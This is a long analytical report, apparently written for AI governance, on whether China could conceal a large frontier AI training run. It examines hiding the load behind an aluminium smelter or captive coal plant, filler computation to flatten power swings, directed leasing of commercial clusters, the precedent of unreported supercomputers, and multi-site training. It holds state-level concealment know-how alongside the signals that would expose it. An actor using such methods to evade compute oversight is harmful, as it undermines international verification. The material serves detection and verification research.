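Coal stocks have been inconsistent with official electricity figures before. In 2012, Chinese power executives said local officials were forcing plant managers to hide a slump in electricity demand from Beijing (Taipei Times, 2012). Meanwhile, record piles of unburned coal were building up at the country's biggest storage sites.

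### National and local statistics

China used 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's total power use exceeds 10 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026). The example run would use 2 TWh, which the country uses in an hour and 45 minutes. While the run lasted, it would add less than 0.1% to national demand, far less than the change from a hot week.

A large load is easier to spot in a city's electricity figures. Between 2017 and 2020, a company in the city of Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, ran about 160,000 cryptocurrency mining machines and used about 10% of the city's electricity, according to a state television series cited in *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary* (Yang, 2023). If each machine drew about 1 kW, the company used around 160 MW. The example run would need six times as much, which would raise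 the city's consumption by nearly 60%.

Chinese authorities have noticed local jumps like this before. In May 2021 they concluded that cryptocurrency mining farms were a key reason for rising coal demand in parts of the country. Fortune's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021) reports that this helped trigger the campaign against mining.

An extra 0.94 GW would stand out much less in the part of Shandong where Weiqiao has its power stations. Each year's figures also usually appear in a local yearbook the following year, by which time a 90-day run would probably be over.

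### The shape of the load

A smelter's power demand barely changes, because the cells have to stay hot and can freeze solid if the power fails for more than a few hours. Demand from training is much less steady, because thousands of chips alternate in step between computing and exchanging results. They draw close to their maximum power while computing and close to idle power while exchanging results.

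*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power readings from a large training job. Most of the variation occurred at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second, and the paper says that swings at this scale can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins et al., 2026) estimates that the power draw of a job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW within milliseconds. In one trace used in that paper, the deepest dips came about every 22 seconds.

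The example run has ten times as many chips, and each draws more power. AI chips account for roughly half to three quarters of a cluster's IT power. If the power draw of all the run's chips fell by 80% at once, the load would drop by 300 to 450 MW and then jump back, repeatedly for three months. This is probably an upper estimate, because the chips in a large cluster never change power at exactly the same moment. The measurements also come from Nvidia hardware, and Huawei's may behave differently.

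A smelter's steady load can't hide the power swings from AI training, because the combined load still swings. Inference doesn't create similar patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), so someone with a fast power meter can also use the swings to tell training from inference.

Power oscillations can affect the grid far from their source. In January 2019, the output of a faulty power station in Florida began to swing by about 200 MW, and the oscillation spread through the grid until operators took the unit out of service. Jensen and colleagues write that it damaged generators hundreds of miles away, while Choukse and colleagues say it caused no serious disruption. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle a second.

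In principle, someone measuring grid frequency in another Chinese province might notice a large training run if its operator had not smoothed its power draw, but finding the site would be much harder.

Training can also make power draw fluctuate at two frequencies at once. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fast fluctuations of 5 to 30 cycles a second during the high-power phase of a slower cycle. The paper focuses on the slower cycle because that is the one that can make generators swing against each other.

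A captive plant cut off from the public grid would keep the load's power swings away from outside instruments, but its few generators would have to absorb them. Jensen and colleagues note that a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute, so one turbine would need at least 15 minutes to follow a 300 MW drop that the chips reverse within seconds. This type of connection therefore hides the load best but is the least able to handle it. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that AI training overwhelms local lines, transformers and protection systems designed for smooth industrial loads, so the smelter's own wiring would not help either.

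#### What smoothing costs

Operators can flatten the load by giving the chips pointless work whenever they would otherwise go idle. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes this method on a 150 MW cluster of about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. A small program ran constantly in the background and backed off when it interfered with the real work. It completely removed the power pulses from training and slowed the training by less than 3%. Choukse and colleagues kept the slowdown from a similar program below 5%, though it occupied many ordinary processors.

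Nvidia's newer chips can also keep their power draw above a set floor. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the floor at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Because the chips can also briefly exceed their rated power, their draw could still vary by about a fifth of that rating. For the example run, that swing might be 100 MW, which is small enough for a large grid to handle but still unlike a smelter's load.

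Batteries, which charge when the chips pause and discharge when the chips restart, waste less energy than filler computation. Jensen and colleagues built a 10 kW prototype for about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt, and estimate that the design would add less than 1.25% to the cost of a modern Nvidia rack. In a test with an old two-GPU server, the design used 19% less energy than filler computation. Nobody has yet published results for it on a whole cluster.

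At that price, batteries for the example run would cost about $260 million. Filler computation would instead add three to five days to the run, and the electricity would cost less than $20 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a run of only 90 days, filler is cheaper.

Little of this counts as *concealment cost*, because an open run of this size would also have to smooth its load to protect the grid. For the same reason, a perfectly flat load is no longer good evidence against training, though large swings are still some evidence for it.

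### Bitcoin mining after the ban

Bitcoin miners in China have already tried, on a large scale, to hide computers from people who were looking for them. Miners run machines that make trillions of guesses a second at a mathematical puzzle to win new coins. China had more bitcoin mining than any other country until the government banned it in 2021.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) tracked China's share of world mining using location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power. The reported share fell to zero in July and August 2021, jumped to 22% in September and was 21% in January 2022.

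The Cambridge researchers think many miners never stopped, but routed their connections through other countries until they felt safe enough to use Chinese relays again. They don't believe that miners rebuilt so much in a month. The same rerouting explains why Germany and Ireland appear in the data with several per cent of world mining but no known mines.

The Cambridge figures imply that Chinese machines made about 40 quintillion guesses a second in January 2022. If the machines of the time used 50 to 80 joules per trillion guesses, they drew 2 to 3 GW, two to three times as much as the example run. The government, which controls the grid companies and the police, had imposed a ban half a year earlier.

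Bitcoin mining in China also continued in later years. Reuters reported that by the end of October 2025 China was back in third place with 14% of world mining, as miners took advantage of cheap electricity and a data center boom in some energy-rich provinces (GulfBase, 2025). Industry sources cited in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) said much of the activity was in Xinjiang, but no public data shows where in the country the machines are.

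#### How miners hid and how inspectors found them

One miner, who gave his name as Ben, described his methods to CNBC in a report carried by NBC Washington. He spread his machines over several sites so that none stood out on the grid, and took power directly from small local sources off the grid, such as dams. He also disguised where his internet traffic came from.

Inspectors often started with that traffic. In Jiangsu province they identified 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining, Forkast reported. Together the machines used 260,000 kWh a day, an average of about 11 MW. That is only 2.4 kW per address, about as much as an electric kettle, so inspectors would not have found most of them from electricity meter readings.

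In neighbouring Zhejiang, investigators traced addresses to state agencies, companies and schools, according to Forkast's *China's Zhejiang province busts covert crypto mining operations*. The central government also promised to monitor electricity use more closely.

Miners were exposed because their machines have to communicate with a mining pool. A training cluster at a single site doesn't need to contact an outside pool, so the method that worked in Jiangsu would probably fail against it. But mining machines are easier to scatter than a training cluster because each works independently. An owner can put two in a school basement and ten beside a dam. The survival of 2 to 3 GW of scattered machines is therefore weak evidence that anyone could hide 0.94 GW in one place.

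The Fuzhou company is a closer parallel, because it was one large user with official protection. Xiao Yi, the city's Communist Party chief, promoted it as a "big data" and "cloud computing" business. He had departments invent statistics and reclassify its electricity use. He also told the company to put on a show for visiting officials (Shen, 2023, *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession*). Beijing had told local governments in 2018 to help miners leave the business, but the company still used a tenth of the city's power in 2020.

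The central government would have an easier time hiding a pooled run than Xiao had hiding the company from his superiors, because the grid company, the statistics office and the inspectors would all answer to it. Foreigners would also lack the meter readings and internet records that Chinese inspectors used. If a city official could falsify the record of one large power user for years, the central government could almost certainly do it for one season.

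China would still have to tell some of its own people about the project. Energy and environmental inspectors who didn't know about it might arrive at the captive plant and ask where the power was going. The leadership could order them to stay away, but then another office would know that this plant was special.

### What it would cost

Beijing could shut down a smelter and use its power, or keep the smelter running and build more generation. The estimates below use assumed prices for aluminium and for Chinese coal plants.

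| Item | Added cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Metal lost during the run | $0.4 billion | 150,000 tonnes at $2,700 each |
| Metal lost in a six-month shutdown | $0.8 billion | 300,000 tonnes at the same price |
| New coal plant, if the smelter keeps running | $0.7–1.0 billion | 1.2 GW at $600–800 per kW |

The six-month figure is more realistic for a shutdown. Workers need time to install and test the chips, and a smelter can't restart hundreds of frozen cells in a day. But the loss in the table is too high, because an idle smelter doesn't buy alumina or carbon. Either way, the loss is at most about 3% of the roughly $30 billion an open run would cost.

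A smelter already has high-voltage lines, but its rectifiers, which convert the supply into a very large direct current for the smelting cells, can't power servers. The state would have to install new transformers. An open data center would need those too, so the substation adds little to the cost of hiding.

Even a one-year delay would hurt Beijing far more than the lost metal, because frontier runs are growing so quickly. The potline buildings are hot and full of corrosive dust and strong magnetic fields, so nobody would put servers in them while the smelter was running. The chips need clean halls with their own cooling. Building new halls would take about two years, as at Horinger, and converting warehouses or an empty smelter might take one. A new coal plant could easily take two or three.

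Recent moves in the aluminium industry could shorten the wait. Much production has shifted to Yunnan province for its hydropower, and in early 2021 Shandong announced the closure of 2.5 GW of captive coal plants. A former smelter site might still have power lines, a railway, large sheds and idle generators, but it would no longer have a smelter to explain its power use.

### How the disguise would fail

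The first sign of the hidden load could be a mismatch between a smelter's electricity use and its metal output. If a smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year kept running while the chips drew on its supply, its apparent electricity use would rise from 13.5 MWh per tonne to about 30, more than any working smelter would need. For a group that makes 5 million tonnes, the figure would rise only to about 15 MWh. That is still high for modern plants, but underreporting power use or overstating metal output would hide it on paper.

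Fictitious aluminium output would be harder to pass off as real. Most Chinese aluminium stays in the country, so foreign buyers might not miss 150,000 tonnes, but Chinese customers and traders follow the output of individual smelters because it affects prices. If a large smelter stopped production, they would want to know why. An analyst studying satellite images might also see a power station working at full output beside a smelter that was taking no deliveries of alumina.

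New power plants would also be visible. The research group Global Energy Monitor has identified captive coal plants across the Chinese aluminium industry, and Ember used its data to map them. If a smelter added 1 GW of generating capacity but no potlines, someone comparing the two could notice the mismatch.

Cooling equipment is the physical feature that would look most out of place at a metal works. A smelter turns about half of its electricity into chemical energy in the metal, and much of the rest leaves as hot air through roof vents. The example run would need its 25 to 31 large cooling towers, or an equivalent.

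A captive coal plant provides better cover than the smelter because it already has large cooling equipment. A plant that generates 0.94 GW of electricity also has to get rid of roughly 0.94 GW of heat. With the data center next door, the site would have about twice the cooling its generators needed. An analyst could work that out from good images, but would first need a reason to measure the cooling at this one power station out of hundreds.

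By 2026, a data center beside a coal plant was no longer unusual in itself. That year, China's annual government work report mentioned combining computing with electricity supply for the first time. The Huainan government's *Huainan Is Securing an Emerging Field of Synergy of Computing Power* (2026) promotes the coal city in Anhui as a place to do this, with 19.6 GW of thermal power running or under construction. A site manager there could admit to having a data center and lie only about its size or customers, which is easier than disguising it as a smelter.

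The employees would also make the site harder to hide. A large smelter and its power station employ well over a thousand people, most of whom live nearby and have never worked on a secret project. They would know that the potlines had stopped while the generators had not, or that the new halls received no alumina and produced no metal. Even if guards kept them out of the halls, they could still go home and discuss what they had noticed.

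Local politics is also a risk. Investigators started by opening a case against Xiao in May 2021, rather than by detaining the Fuzhou machines' customers or a talkative engineer. State television broadcast the false statistics and staged visits nationwide in January 2023. A purge of provincial officials or a bribery case at an aluminium company could expose a hidden training site in the same way, unless the investigators knew to leave it out.

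## Running inside commercial clusters under a cover story

Beijing could leave the chips in commercial data centers at publicly known locations and run the whole project there. The operators would have to lie only about the customer, by saying that an ordinary one had rented the chips. The state would not have to dig tunnels or shut a smelter, but it would still have to hide a contract and a very large training job, and keep the people who ran it from revealing what they knew.

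Epoch AI, which uses satellite images to study data centers, acknowledges on its website that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, or how much they use. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes this passage and explains that AI companies rent computing power from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and sometimes keep secret which buildings a contract covers. Epoch AI has this problem even in the United States, where it can also read building permits and local legal documents, and it has much less information to work with in Inner Mongolia.

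### What outsiders learn about tenants

Public evidence doesn't establish who uses Huawei's Horinger campus or for what. Cottier and Bye could count its cooling towers and estimate its chips, but they wrote only that it probably serves a diverse set of users. Huawei's documents describe the servers there as suitable for both training and inference, so we can't tell from the equipment list how the chips are used.

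Outsiders learn more about who owns a data center than about who rents capacity in it. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and SCSP, lists 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers that Strider identified from Chinese-language sources, of which 106 were operating. It records each site's address, capacity, owner, operator and technology suppliers where Strider could find them. At least 88 of the 856 organisations involved had documented ties to the PLA, the arms industry or bodies under American sanctions.

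Such a search can reveal that a military supplier helped build a data center, but not what share of the chips the military uses. One organisation in ten has ties of this kind, which makes them too common to single out a site. A pooled run could also use sites that have none.

Large contracts with anonymous customers are already routine in Chinese business news, so one more would attract little attention. In the summer of 2026 the listed company Hec Tech announced a computing deal worth up to $2.2 billion, soon after another worth up to 12 billion yuan. Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026) describes the customer in the earlier deal only as a corporate client. A subsidiary of Xingyun Technology signed a five-year lease worth 5.5 billion yuan with another unnamed customer, according to SMM's *4090 시장 차별화 뚜렷 싱윈테크놀로지의 55억 컴퓨팅 파워 초대형 수주 주목*.

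### How the state could get the chips

The state-owned telecom carriers could buy the AI chips. They already take direction from Beijing on computing power. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), a national plan translated by CSET, lists among its issuers SASAC, the agency that supervises central state companies. The carriers also buy AI chips so often that another order would look normal.

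But companies like China Mobile buy their chips through public tenders. In August 2026 China Mobile posted the results of a tender for its data center in Hohhot, according to 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026). The round covered 3,840 Ascend cards and brought the site's total to more than 10,000, for 3.35 billion yuan. The example run needs up to fifty times as many. Foreign analysts could use a series of such tenders to work out how many chips each city was getting, but not what the chips were for.

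The carriers' existing chips would not be enough. gmt8press (2025), a minor outlet, reported that the three big carriers had just over 100 exaflops of AI capacity in September 2025. An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the carriers had about 100,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of what the example run needs.

*Directed leasing* would give better cover. A research institute or an AI company would sign an ordinary lease, and officials would privately tell the cloud provider to accept it. The provider's staff would see a real contract and real payments. Companies can already rent Huawei chips for huge training jobs. In 2025 Huawei Cloud said that it could link 432 of its CloudMatrix systems into a cluster of up to 160,000 cards, about a third as many as the example run would use (环球网's *华为云基于CloudMatrix384的昇腾AI云服务全面上线* (2025)). Even government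 money in the lease would have an innocent explanation. Shanghai, for example, subsidises 10% of the rent for companies that train large models on local computing power.

The rental market alone is too small for this to work. Yicai's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports a talk in which Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud put rentals at about 5% of China's computing supply. If that share holds for the 2 to 6 million H100e inside China, the whole market is 100,000 to 300,000 H100e, less than the 380,000 the example run needs. The state would have to persuade companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to lease out chips they now keep for themselves. Xie expects rentals to reach 30% of supply within three years, which would make leasing a much better disguise.

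Requisitioning computing capacity would be the simplest method but the hardest to explain. China's 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state take over civilian equipment, with compensation, once it has ordered a mobilisation. A formal order would reach too many officials for a secret project, so Beijing would more likely give each company quiet instructions. No contract would appear in the companies' filings. But their data halls would be in full use with no customer to show for it, and their revenue would fall. They would have to blame repairs or upgrades for three months or more.

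Beijing could combine the methods by taking chips from the carriers and paying the internet companies. It would then need several cover stories that were consistent with one another.

### Customers, rivals and software

The chips for the example run were already scarce in 2026. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that buyers had taken every available 910C. According to *有钱也买不到？* (佳明, 2026), ByteDance and Alibaba had bought all of Huawei's stock, while Tencent, Baidu and iFlytek waited in line. Resellers at one point charged over 30% more than the normal price.

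Customers who lost their chips to a pooled run would have trouble replacing them abroad. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that by November Nvidia was restricting how much computing power its overseas cloud partners could rent to Chinese customers.

This shortage and ChinaTalk's assumption that four fifths of China's chips are idle at any moment could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told the same conference as Xie that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". Training needs large clusters, while much of the spare capacity comes in small pieces, at off-peak hours, or in regions with cheap power and few customers.

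Huawei's older 910B is a good example. SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) found that operators were struggling to rent out one version of it. Potential customers wanted to merge the chips with clusters in their own data centers, but the chips were elsewhere and difficult to move. The state could take these chips without upsetting many customers. A 910C is essentially two 910B processors in one package, so the 600,000 910Bs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 could supply at most about 60% of the example run. The project would also have to join chips at separate sites, which is the problem that put off the other customers.

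Beijing could instead use chips that serve commercial customers during the hours when demand is low. Huawei Cloud advertises an arrangement in which the same chips serve users by day and train models by night. If the project got eight hours a night, 90 days of training would take 270 days. At the recent growth rate, the largest training runs would more than double in size during the extra six months. Finishing in 90 days would require three times as many chips, or 1.5 million.

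The clusters' owners are also rivals. ByteDance would have to give up scarce chips so that a competitor, or a state institute staffed by a competitor's researchers, could train a better model than its own. The state could promise every owner a copy of the model, which would make them more willing to cooperate but would also give more companies a reason to know about the project. A Chinese company would find it difficult to refuse Beijing, but it could more easily cooperate slowly, hand over its worst machines and keep its best engineers on other projects.

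#### Two kinds of chip

Programs written for Nvidia's chips need substantial rewriting to run on Huawei's. DeepSeek has done much of this work for inference. In September 2026 it released six software components for Huawei's Ascend 950, each matching one it had already written for Nvidia, and a framework that runs on both kinds of chip. In December it released the production code for its Ascend servers (赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*).

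Mixing two kinds of chip is easier for inference, because each request can go to one kind or the other. In a training run, all the chips work on the same model and repeatedly combine their results, so the fast ones may have to wait for the slow ones. DeepSeek's documentation lists the Ascend 950 at about 425 trillion operations a second on one important step, against 1,350 trillion for Nvidia's B200. If a cluster had equal numbers of each and gave every chip the same amount of work, the B200s would finish in about a third of the time and then wait, and the cluster would lose about half its capacity.

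Engineers can reduce the loss by giving the faster chips more work, but they would then have to maintain two sets of software, rebalance the load whenever chips failed, and keep small differences in how the chips round numbers from damaging the training.

The example run avoids all this by using only the 910C, but that makes it harder to keep secret. It needs 55% of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026, and 佳明 reports that Huawei had supplied 37 leading AI developers. No single owner is likely to have enough, so the state would have to approach several, perhaps most of the large ones.

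### What the run would cost to rent

Chinese rental prices give a rough estimate of what the owners would lose. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), which mainly reports metal prices, launched a daily index of computing rents in September 2026. The index converts the rents of several Nvidia and Huawei chips into an hourly price for the equivalent of one H100 (SMM, 2026). It stood at 16.535 yuan on 20 November, according to Yicai's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026).

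The example run would use 380,000 H100e for 2,160 hours:

380,000 × 2,160 × 16.535 yuan ≈ 13.6 billion yuan

At 6.75 yuan to the dollar, this is about $2.0 billion. Other prices give very different answers.

| Price used | Yuan per hour | Value of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the rent of an Ascend 910B | 4.7–7.6 per chip | $0.7–1.2 billion |
| SMM's index | 16.5 per H100e | $2.0 billion |
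| Rent of an Nvidia H200 | 24 per chip | $2.9 billion |
| DeepSeek's revenue from its users | 118 per chip | $19 billion |

The first row is probably too low, because the 910B was hard to rent out and the 910C was scarce. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and customers pay extra for it. The H200 price comes from SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month*, assuming eight chips per server.

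DeepSeek's figure is what each Ascend 950DT earned from paying users at 80% load and off-peak prices. At that rate, a chip would earn about 255,000 yuan in 90 days, roughly what Huawei was quoting for a new one. Half a million older chips could not all earn this much, because demand is limited and more supply would push prices down. But with earnings this high, a company with plenty of customers would fight to keep its chips, even if the state offered the market rent.

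SMM's index is the best basis for a central estimate, though it covers ordinary contracts for whole servers and includes value-added tax. A state that needed more than the entire rental market would not get ordinary terms. It might pay far more or set the price itself.

An open pooled run would displace the same customers, so most of the $2.0 billion is not *concealment cost*. If secrecy slowed the training by 20%, the extra 22.5 days would add about $0.5 billion. Leaving the chips where they are also avoids the loss of about $1.3 billion in rent if they sat idle for two months during a move to a hidden site.

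### How the cover would fail

#### Shortages and prices

A sudden loss of 380,000 H100e would push up rents, which anyone can now track. But rents and chip prices also rise for ordinary reasons. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for the 950DT, up 20% to 50% in two months, because high-bandwidth memory was scarce (电子技术应用ChinaAET's *单卡最高超25万，华为AI芯片大涨价！* (2026)). Treating every jump as a sign of a secret project would have produced several false alarms that year.

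The timing would reveal more than the price. If operators in different provinces stopped offering the same chip within the same few weeks, then offered it again three or four months later, memory shortages would not explain it. Few outsiders are likely to track such changes closely. SMM does not name the 910C among the chips in its index, so the index might not reflect the loss until displaced customers began renting other chips.

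#### Company accounts

A requisition would reduce a cloud company's revenue, and investors would ask why. With a lease at the market rate, the accounts would show a large new customer instead of a drop in revenue. The rent for the example run would be about 50 times what Xingyun's 5.5 billion yuan lease brings in over three months, so the state would probably have to spread the rent across many contracts and several providers.

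Chinese securities rules let companies withhold state secrets. Companies that also list in New York or Hong Kong face foreign auditors and quarterly questions from analysts. But they usually publish their results weeks after the quarter ends, so the results might expose a 90-day run only when it was nearly over or finished.

#### Slower public services

Popular AI services provide a faster warning. DeepSeek has reported that one of its models, running on Huawei chips, starts responding to half of all requests within 277 milliseconds and then produces 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Anyone with an account can check whether the service has become slower. Outsiders can also follow traffic through OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many companies' models. China's share of that traffic was 119.1 trillion tokens in one week of November 2026.

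Slow service is weak evidence by itself, because a popular new model can overload a company's servers. Users might also barely notice a chip shortage in China, since companies abroad can run the models that Chinese labs release openly. A careful government would leave the best-known apps alone and take chips from internal research and experiments. That would hide the shortage from the public but not from the companies' researchers, who are best able to guess the cause.

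#### Engineers

Staff at a commercial data center know how big each job is. Technicians who see 50,000 chips reserved for one customer for three months will realise that someone is training a very large model. Unlike soldiers, these staff have had no security vetting. They also change employers often and have to answer customers who want their capacity back.

The cover story would limit what staff could reveal. A technician who believes the customer is a large private company would tell a reporter just that. The main risk of a leak would come from people who know the story is false, such as the executives the government contacted and the engineers who connect the sites.

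#### A model that is too good

The finished model could also expose the run. Researchers estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with a trillion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each token) would need about 170 trillion training tokens to use up the example run's 10^27 operations. If its developer claimed only 20 trillion tokens, the declared training would account for about 12% of those operations.

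Outsiders can count the parameters of an openly released model, but they have to trust the developer about how many tokens it was trained on. They could become suspicious if the model was much better than others with the same declared compute, but better algorithms would explain the difference equally well. The same argument arose in January 2025, when DeepSeek surprised the industry and the American executive Alexandr Wang said it had about 50,000 H100s that it couldn't talk about. His claim spread widely but didn't establish how DeepSeek had trained its models.

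Beijing could avoid the problem by keeping the model secret, or by offering it as a service with no technical report. In any case, the training would be over by the time anyone outside could study the model.

### The supercomputers China stopped reporting

China has kept large computers out of the public record before, though only partly. The TOP500, published every June and November, ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a test in which a computer solves a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Operators run the test themselves and decide whether to submit the result.

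Chinese institutions used to be eager to take part. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the test and co-founded the list, said they saw a top-ten place as a trophy, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*. China's Tianhe-2 took first place in 2013. Global Times (2021) reported that the list included 186 Chinese systems by mid-2021.

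The publicity led to American restrictions. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying chips for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, and in April 2021 it put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on a trade blacklist.

In March 2021, a month before the blacklisting, two new Chinese machines, *OceanLight* (with Sunway processors) and *Tianhe-3* (with Phytium processors), each exceeded one exaflop on Linpack, which no other country's computers had done. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* attributes that date to an unnamed source. China submitted neither result to the TOP500.

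Their existence stayed secret for about seven months. In late October The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that both machines were running. It first put each machine's peak speed at about 1.3 exaflops and its sustained speed at 1.05, according to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*. In November David Kahaner, who runs a programme that follows Asian technology, gave further details at a supercomputing conference. By then the estimate for Tianhe-3's peak had risen to 1.7 exaflops, according to FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500*.

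Some of Kahaner's details matched papers that Chinese scientists had published. The scientists wanted credit for their simulations, and they had to include some details of the machine so that readers could judge the results. *New Sunway*, a set of technical notes on OceanLight, draws on such material to list the processor's 390 cores, its memory, its speed in several number formats and how groups of 256 nodes connect.

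China withheld the official scores for much longer. A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" (*China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). Dongarra confirmed to the same newspaper that he had received no results for OceanLight or Tianhe-3 (*No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*). The American machine Frontier therefore became the first exascale computer on the Top500 list in 2022.

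China returned to the top of the TOP500 supercomputer ranking only in June 2026, with a computer in Shenzhen called LineShine. It reached 2.198 exaflops and kept first place in November (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). China still had only 18 systems on the list. LineShine uses Chinese processors throughout (Ma, *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, 2026). That may be why Beijing was willing to show it, since American sanctions could do less damage to a machine with no American parts.

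The case is an imperfect guide to a pooled run. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* suggests that China may have leaked the news on purpose, to get credit for reaching an exaflop first without publishing a score that Frontier might slightly beat. Specialists were also expecting these machines, because China had spent years developing exascale prototypes. And a pooled run would serve one team that could be forbidden to publish, unlike a supercomputer, which serves many research groups that want to publish.

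All of this suggests that a pooled run might stay secret for longer than the supercomputers did. Even seven months of secrecy could be enough, since a run in existing buildings might need only five or six. If news of the run leaked as slowly as news of the supercomputers did, a foreign government would learn of it too late to interfere.

### The "dark compute" claim

In April 2026 The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post article, suggested that China might already have a vast hidden reserve of computing power. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had announced that the country's AI computing power had reached 1,882 exaflops, and the article compared this with the total for Chinese machines on the TOP500. The 6,000-fold ratio implies a TOP500 total of about 0.3 exaflops.

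The two figures measure different things. The TOP500 counts 64-bit calculations, which scientific simulations need. AI works well with much less precise numbers, which chips can process far faster. OceanLight's processor does about 14 trillion 64-bit operations a second and 55 trillion 16-bit ones. An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16-bit operations as at 64-bit ones. TOP500 scores also come from a speed test, while national totals usually add up the chips' rated speeds.

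The article itself makes the first of these corrections, which would lower the official figure to about 120 to 230 exaflops in TOP500 terms. That is still roughly 400 to 700 times the listed total.

Most of what remains comes from AI clusters missing from the TOP500, because cloud companies rarely submit them, in China or anywhere else. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has at least 1.1 million H100e, or about 1,100 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 600 times the score of El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the list. A gap this large between the list and a country's actual computing power is not, by itself, evidence of a secret state reserve.

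A single machine can also change the ratio a lot. LineShine alone added 2.2 exaflops to China's listed total two months after the story appeared. If the official figure is held constant, that addition cuts the ratio from 6,000 to less than 900 before correcting for number format, and to about 100 or less after correcting for it.

The official figure is unsurprising. If it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's independent median estimate of 1.8 million inside China. A ministry also announced it at a press event, which suggests it wasn't a secret. Neither count would reliably include undeclared military chips, so the match doesn't rule them out, but the story provides no evidence of any.

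Outsiders know much less about where the computing power is than about how much there is. Strider linked about 750 exaflops to specific sites, including some that were only planned. Even if developers had finished all of these sites by April 2026, they would account for 40% of the ministry's total. Some of the rest is in sites that companies announced after Strider's search ended in early 2025, and different ways of counting may explain more of it.

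## Spreading the training across many sites

If Beijing divided the example run's chips among several sites, each site would look more ordinary than a single huge one, and losing one would not end the run. But the sites would all have to train the same model while hundreds of kilometres apart.

### Why training usually stays in one place

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and work out how every parameter should change. This set of proposed changes is called the gradient. When many chips share the work, each group processes part of the batch with its own copy of the model. The groups then average their gradients to keep the copies identical, and no group can start the next step until it has the average.

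Traffic is much heavier within a group because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Each chip holds part of the model and constantly passes partial results to the others. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips in a data center updating each other several times a second. In a multi-site run, each site would therefore hold at least one complete copy of the model and exchange only gradients with the other sites.

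Those gradients are still large. For a model with 10^12 parameters at two bytes each, the gradient is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. If the sites exchange it at every step, and a step takes 10 seconds, each site needs a link of

16 terabits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second

This is enough only if the chips can keep computing during the transfer. If they had to wait for it, they would be idle half the time. To keep the wait to 5% of a step, the link would need to carry about 32 terabits per second.

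If the sites exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the requirement falls to

16 terabits ÷ 5,000 seconds = 3.2 gigabits per second

An ordinary business internet connection can carry that much. Beijing could therefore give the sites very fast links or use a training method that needs fewer exchanges.

### Very fast links

Epoch AI worked out what it would take to connect sites with fast links for a hypothetical 10 GW training run, which would use about ten times the example run's power. The data centers would sit beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. The model would use only 4 trillion of its 72 trillion parameters for each token, but the links would have to carry changes to all 72 trillion about once every five seconds.

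A signal in fibre covers a kilometre in about 5 microseconds, so it crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradient takes about 190 milliseconds more, even at 6 petabits per second, which is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The two delays total less than 5% of the time a training step takes, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

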